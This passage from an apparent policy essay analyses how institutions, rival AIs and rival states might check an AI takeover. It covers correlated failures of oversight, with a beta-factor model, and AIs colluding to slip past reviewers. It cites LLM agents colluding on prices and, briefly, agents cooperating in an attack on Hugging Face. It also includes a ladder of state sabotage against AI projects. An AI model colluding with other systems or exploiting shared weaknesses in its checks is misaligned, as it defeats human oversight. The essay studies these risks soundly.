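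Courts are also slow, and they need other people to carry out their rulings. In June 2026 Legion Legaltech challenged the order against Anthropic 11 days after the Commerce Department issued it, and the government lifted the order a week later. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster, but only after someone has noticed a problem and brought a case. Courts might well restrain an AI actor that needs years to become self-sufficient, but they would probably be too late if it needed only three weeks.

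Madison also considered protecting the weak from the strong by relying on a ruler independent of everybody, such as a hereditary king. He called this "a precarious security" because the ruler might side with the strong or turn against both. The same objection applies to the hope that a well-meaning superintelligence would keep the peace among humans.

### Knowledge that no centre has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against economists who thought a central board could plan an economy. Much of what the board would need to know is local and temporary. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a ship is leaving half empty. Statistics lose this detail because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

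That person can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the world from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and tens of thousands of users start using less, though hardly any of them need to know about the mine. On this view, an AI that tried to run a whole economy from one centre would either waste a great deal or have to leave decisions to people who might not do what it wanted.

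But Hayek was explaining how well a central authority can use resources, which is different from whether it can stay in power. The Soviet Union planned its economy badly but lasted nearly seventy years. An AI actor content to rule a poorer world could stay in power despite a lot of waste, unless it had to compete with richer rivals or needed the economy to supply its chips.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that even a superintelligence would need prices. People have long hoped that computers would make central planning work, and the essay recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962 and how the economist Oskar Lange called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". In July 2026 an AI company, Thinking Machines, used Hayek's argument against centralised intelligence. It said that productive knowledge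 is tacit, fleeting and held privately by the people who acquired it through their work. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quotes the passage from the Wall Street Journal.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It can turn know-how that used to stay in someone's head into data that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more data at once. They illustrate the second effect with a firm that has *N* local managers and a headquarters able to coordinate only *K* of their sites. Let λ be how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when the headquarters coordinates the sites, and α the share of its uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

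λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If the headquarters can coordinate only 20 of them, central ownership is sure to be better only if coordination makes effort about six times as valuable. If AI lets it coordinate all 100, about 1.2 times is enough. This assumes that the headquarters can obtain the local knowledge.

Some firms centralised such decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart's head office later decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from roughly half to a third. These cases show that a centre can run a very large firm. They are weaker evidence that one could run a whole economy, because Walmart could still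 learn from outside markets what its goods, land and workers were worth.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also move outwards from the centre. A café chain's headquarters staff know a lot about marketing and supply chains that its local managers do not. If AI gave the managers that knowledge, they might leave and open their own cafés. One person with AI might do the work of a department, and AI may spread as quickly as personal computers and the internet did. But he adds that this spread would also put dangerous tools in more people's hands.

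Hayek's limit probably still applies to an AI actor, but less strongly than it did to Soviet planners. People can refuse to share what they know, and an employee who expects a machine to replace him has good reason to refuse. But many people already describe their work to a chatbot every day, and knowledge scattered among millions of people is less of an obstacle if they all give it to the same company. In *Would AI enabled communism work*, a commentary in Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu grants that Hayek's point may survive language models, but warns that the companies building them are in the business of centralising information.

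### Overlapping authorities

In the 1950s many scholars thought American cities had too many governments. A single metropolitan area might contain dozens of towns, water agencies and police departments, and reformers wanted to merge them. Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. Ostrom (2010) recalls in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* that they never found a large department that did better than the smaller ones at direct services to citizens.

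A polycentric system has many formally independent centres of decision-making that work at different scales. Small authorities know local conditions and can try different methods. Larger ones can act against what Ostrom calls "local tyrants" and against members who do not contribute. Because their responsibilities overlap, one authority may act when another fails to. In September 2026, for instance, California's governor ordered work on a kill switch, although Congress had passed no law on one.

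Ostrom's evidence comes mostly from problems such as policing and water management, where a community can learn from a mistake and do better next year. An attempted AI takeover might not allow a second try. Trial and error would still help with smaller incidents if authorities told each other what had gone wrong.

### How independent the checks are

Suppose that a court, a regulator, a newspaper, a bank and a rival company could each stop an AI actor, and each has a 20 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with a probability of

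0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or 0.032 percent. Now suppose that a fifth of each check's failures come from a cause that disables all five at once. Engineers use the beta factor model for this problem, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for the safety systems of nuclear reactors. If *p* is each part's chance of failing, β the share of failures with a common cause and *n* the number of parts, the chance that they all fail is approximately

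β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

With β at one fifth, this is 0.04 + 0.16⁵, or about 4 percent. That is about 125 times the figure for independent checks.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All of five checks fail | All of ten checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.032% | 0.00001% |
| 5% | 1.02% | 1.00% |
| 20% | 4.01% | 4.00% |
| 50% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

When checks share a cause of failure, doubling their number makes almost no difference, and making the existing five more independent helps much more. If all five use one AI model to read documents and look for suspicious patterns, a hidden loyalty in that model could make them all fail at once. Using models from different developers would lower β, though the developers may still have trained them on much the same text or rent computers from the same company.

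Nobody has measured β for courts and newspapers, so the table can indicate which factors matter but can't provide a forecast. The model leaves out causes that disable only some of the checks, such as three of the five. It also treats failures as accidents, but an AI could choose to act when several institutions were distracted, which would make them fail together more often.

A court that orders a shutdown needs police to enforce it, so the two together are a single check, though they are often counted as two. If each works 80 percent of the time, independently, the check works only 64 percent of the time.

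### Rival AIs

If many companies and governments have advanced AI, perhaps they could stop any one of them that tried to take over. Karnofsky thinks this reasonably answers many fears about new military technology, but not if the AIs share aims that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate with each other. Then the combined strength of all the AIs, compared with that of all humans, would matter. He compares the danger to a civil war, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, then rise together when they see a chance of winning. Years of good behaviour by many AIs would therefore be weak evidence that they would oppose each other in a crisis.

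The balance of power among AIs can shift quickly even if they don't all conspire. Suppose three AIs have 40, 35 and 25 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the largest tries to take over and the other two resist, they have 60 percent to its 40. If the smallest joins the largest, the pair has 65 percent. Humans would therefore have reason to worry about any promises the largest had made to the smallest.

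The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can prevent AI systems from colluding. Members of a conspiracy have to recognise each other, agree on a plan and trust that nobody will expose it. Developers can make each of these harder by training systems separately for different tasks, restricting what they can remember or send to each other, and having them check each other's work. Suppose that an AI's plan has to get past ten AI reviewers, and each has a 70 percent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, all ten will do so with a probability of

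0.7¹⁰ = 0.028

or less than 3 percent. If they are copies of one model that always decide alike, it is 70 percent. Drexler's argument therefore depends on diversity, as the argument for separate institutions does.

There is already some evidence of AI agents working together without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents did this by reacting to each other's prices, so cutting off messages between AI systems may not stop them from working together if each can see what the others do.

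In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went further and worked together on the attack on Hugging Face. Both cases support Karnofsky's worry about copies or close relatives of one model, but they don't test Drexler's proposal well, since it calls for very different systems with tight limits on contact between them.

Rival companies can also restrain each other by competing for customers. Goldfarb expects competition between several models to limit how much power any developer can gain through its platform. A company that raises its prices or abuses its customers will lose some of them, and its competitors have a reason to publicise its mistakes. Competition helps most with faults that customers can see, because a hidden loyalty that made a model no worse at its job would not reduce its developer's sales.

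### Rival states and the threat of sabotage

A rival state can go further than a rival company and attack an AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect this threat to restrain the leading powers. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if one state is about to build a far more capable AI than its rivals have, those rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait. Since every state can foresee this, each has a reason not to try for a monopoly. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

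It sets out a ladder of actions, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. Spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

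Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state trying to protect its project by building underground would need three to five times as long as for ordinary construction, so a site that normally takes two years would take six to ten. The site would also be very expensive and hard to cool or expand. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a danger after it opened.

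The paper concedes that the standoff needs maintenance. It says governments should make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should also build large data centres away from cities and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a dangerous project from one that merely serves customers. The paper suggests that AI inspectors could examine a site's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing its secrets.

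Critics question the comparison with nuclear weapons. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how hard it is to see what a rival's project is doing. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a software improvement may leave no sign that a satellite or a spy could find, so a state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The timing also differs. A nuclear power can still retaliate after an enemy attacks, but a state that waited until its rival had a superintelligence might no longer be able to carry out its threat. It would therefore be under pressure to strike early and on weak evidence.

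"Assured" is also a demanding word. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops a project, *G* what the state expects to gain if it succeeds, and *L* what it loses if rivals disable it. A state that simply weighs the two will hold back only if

*q* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If the project costs $100 billion and success is worth $900 billion, the rivals' sabotage has to work more than 90 percent of the time. If leaders think success is worth $9.9 trillion, it has to work more than 99 percent of the time. Rivals can also raise *L* by threatening a wider conflict, but that makes a mistake more dangerous for everyone.

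Sabotage seems most useful against a government, or a small group controlling one, that needs a giant training site. It would do much less against an AI acting for itself whose copies already run in many countries. Such an AI has no capital city to threaten, and a state that attacked another country's data centres to stop the AI might start a war and still fail.

### Races and the lawsuit over a slowdown

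Dispersed power has a drawback in that one reckless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Before the first atomic test, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more, because falling behind a rival seemed worse. If five competitors each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be

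1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or 41 percent. Adding more competitors would raise it further, even though each of them might also act as a check on the others.

Competing companies may all want to slow down but be unable to do so separately. Suppose there are four leading companies, and each company's pause costs it $4 billion but reduces the expected damage from an accident by $2 billion for each of the four. A company that pauses alone pays $4 billion to save itself $2 billion. If all four pause, each pays $4 billion and saves $8 billion. Each would still prefer to carry on while the other three pause.

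Ostrom found that many small and medium-sized groups cooperate without an outside authority forcing them to, especially if members can earn a reputation for keeping their word and believe that most of the others are complying. The conventional theory of collective action, which predicts that nobody will pause unless forced to, is therefore often too pessimistic. Four companies whose leaders know each other look like a promising group, but they are also competitors, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to.

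On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support.

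The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to a private agreement among the companies. Four executives publicly supporting the same idea on one day is not enough to prove such an agreement, because antitrust law distinguishes companies that act alike from companies that have agreed to do so.

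If there was an agreement, a good motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected that as a defence for suppressing competition. Amodei had foreseen this difficulty and wrote that it would help if the government mediated discussions between the companies "or at least" enabled them.

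The plaintiffs have a reasonable point about power. Companies that can jointly decide how fast AI develops could use the same meetings to keep out new competitors or divide up customers, and would be a step closer to operating as one centralised AI actor. But a rule against combining also makes it harder for them to stop racing. The government could reduce this conflict by permitting narrow, published agreements on safety. That would also give it more influence over the companies, which is a risk if the government itself is trying to concentrate power.

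### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes extending Madison's and Ostrom's ideas to AI. Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues think lawmakers are wrong to treat AI as something familiar, such as a product or an online platform. Product rules cover whether a system is safe to sell, and platform rules cover the content it carries. A model that summarised the news for half a country might satisfy both and still have enormous influence over what people believed.

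Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and enterprises. This classification depends on what the systems do, so nobody has to decide whether they are conscious. They distinguish economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and examine how AI changes who holds each kind. They call for a federal arrangement with many centres of authority, in which the four actors check each other. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers little protection against a government that already controls its courts.

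Distinguishing kinds of power is useful because an AI can gain one kind without the others, and different bodies can respond to each. A competition authority might deal with economic power but have no means of limiting an AI's influence on public opinion. Treating all advanced AI as one actor is less useful, because two rival models may limit each other's power, while copies of a single model working for a ministry, a bank and a newspaper could connect institutions that are supposed to be separate.

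A division of powers for AI would therefore have to cover which systems each institution uses as well as what it may do. Legislators could, for example, forbid a court and the ministry whose decisions it reviews from relying on the same model. Buying and maintaining two systems would cost more, and the developers would have to show that they were really different. But using different systems would reduce the share of failures with a common cause, whereas adding another regulator that used the same model would not.
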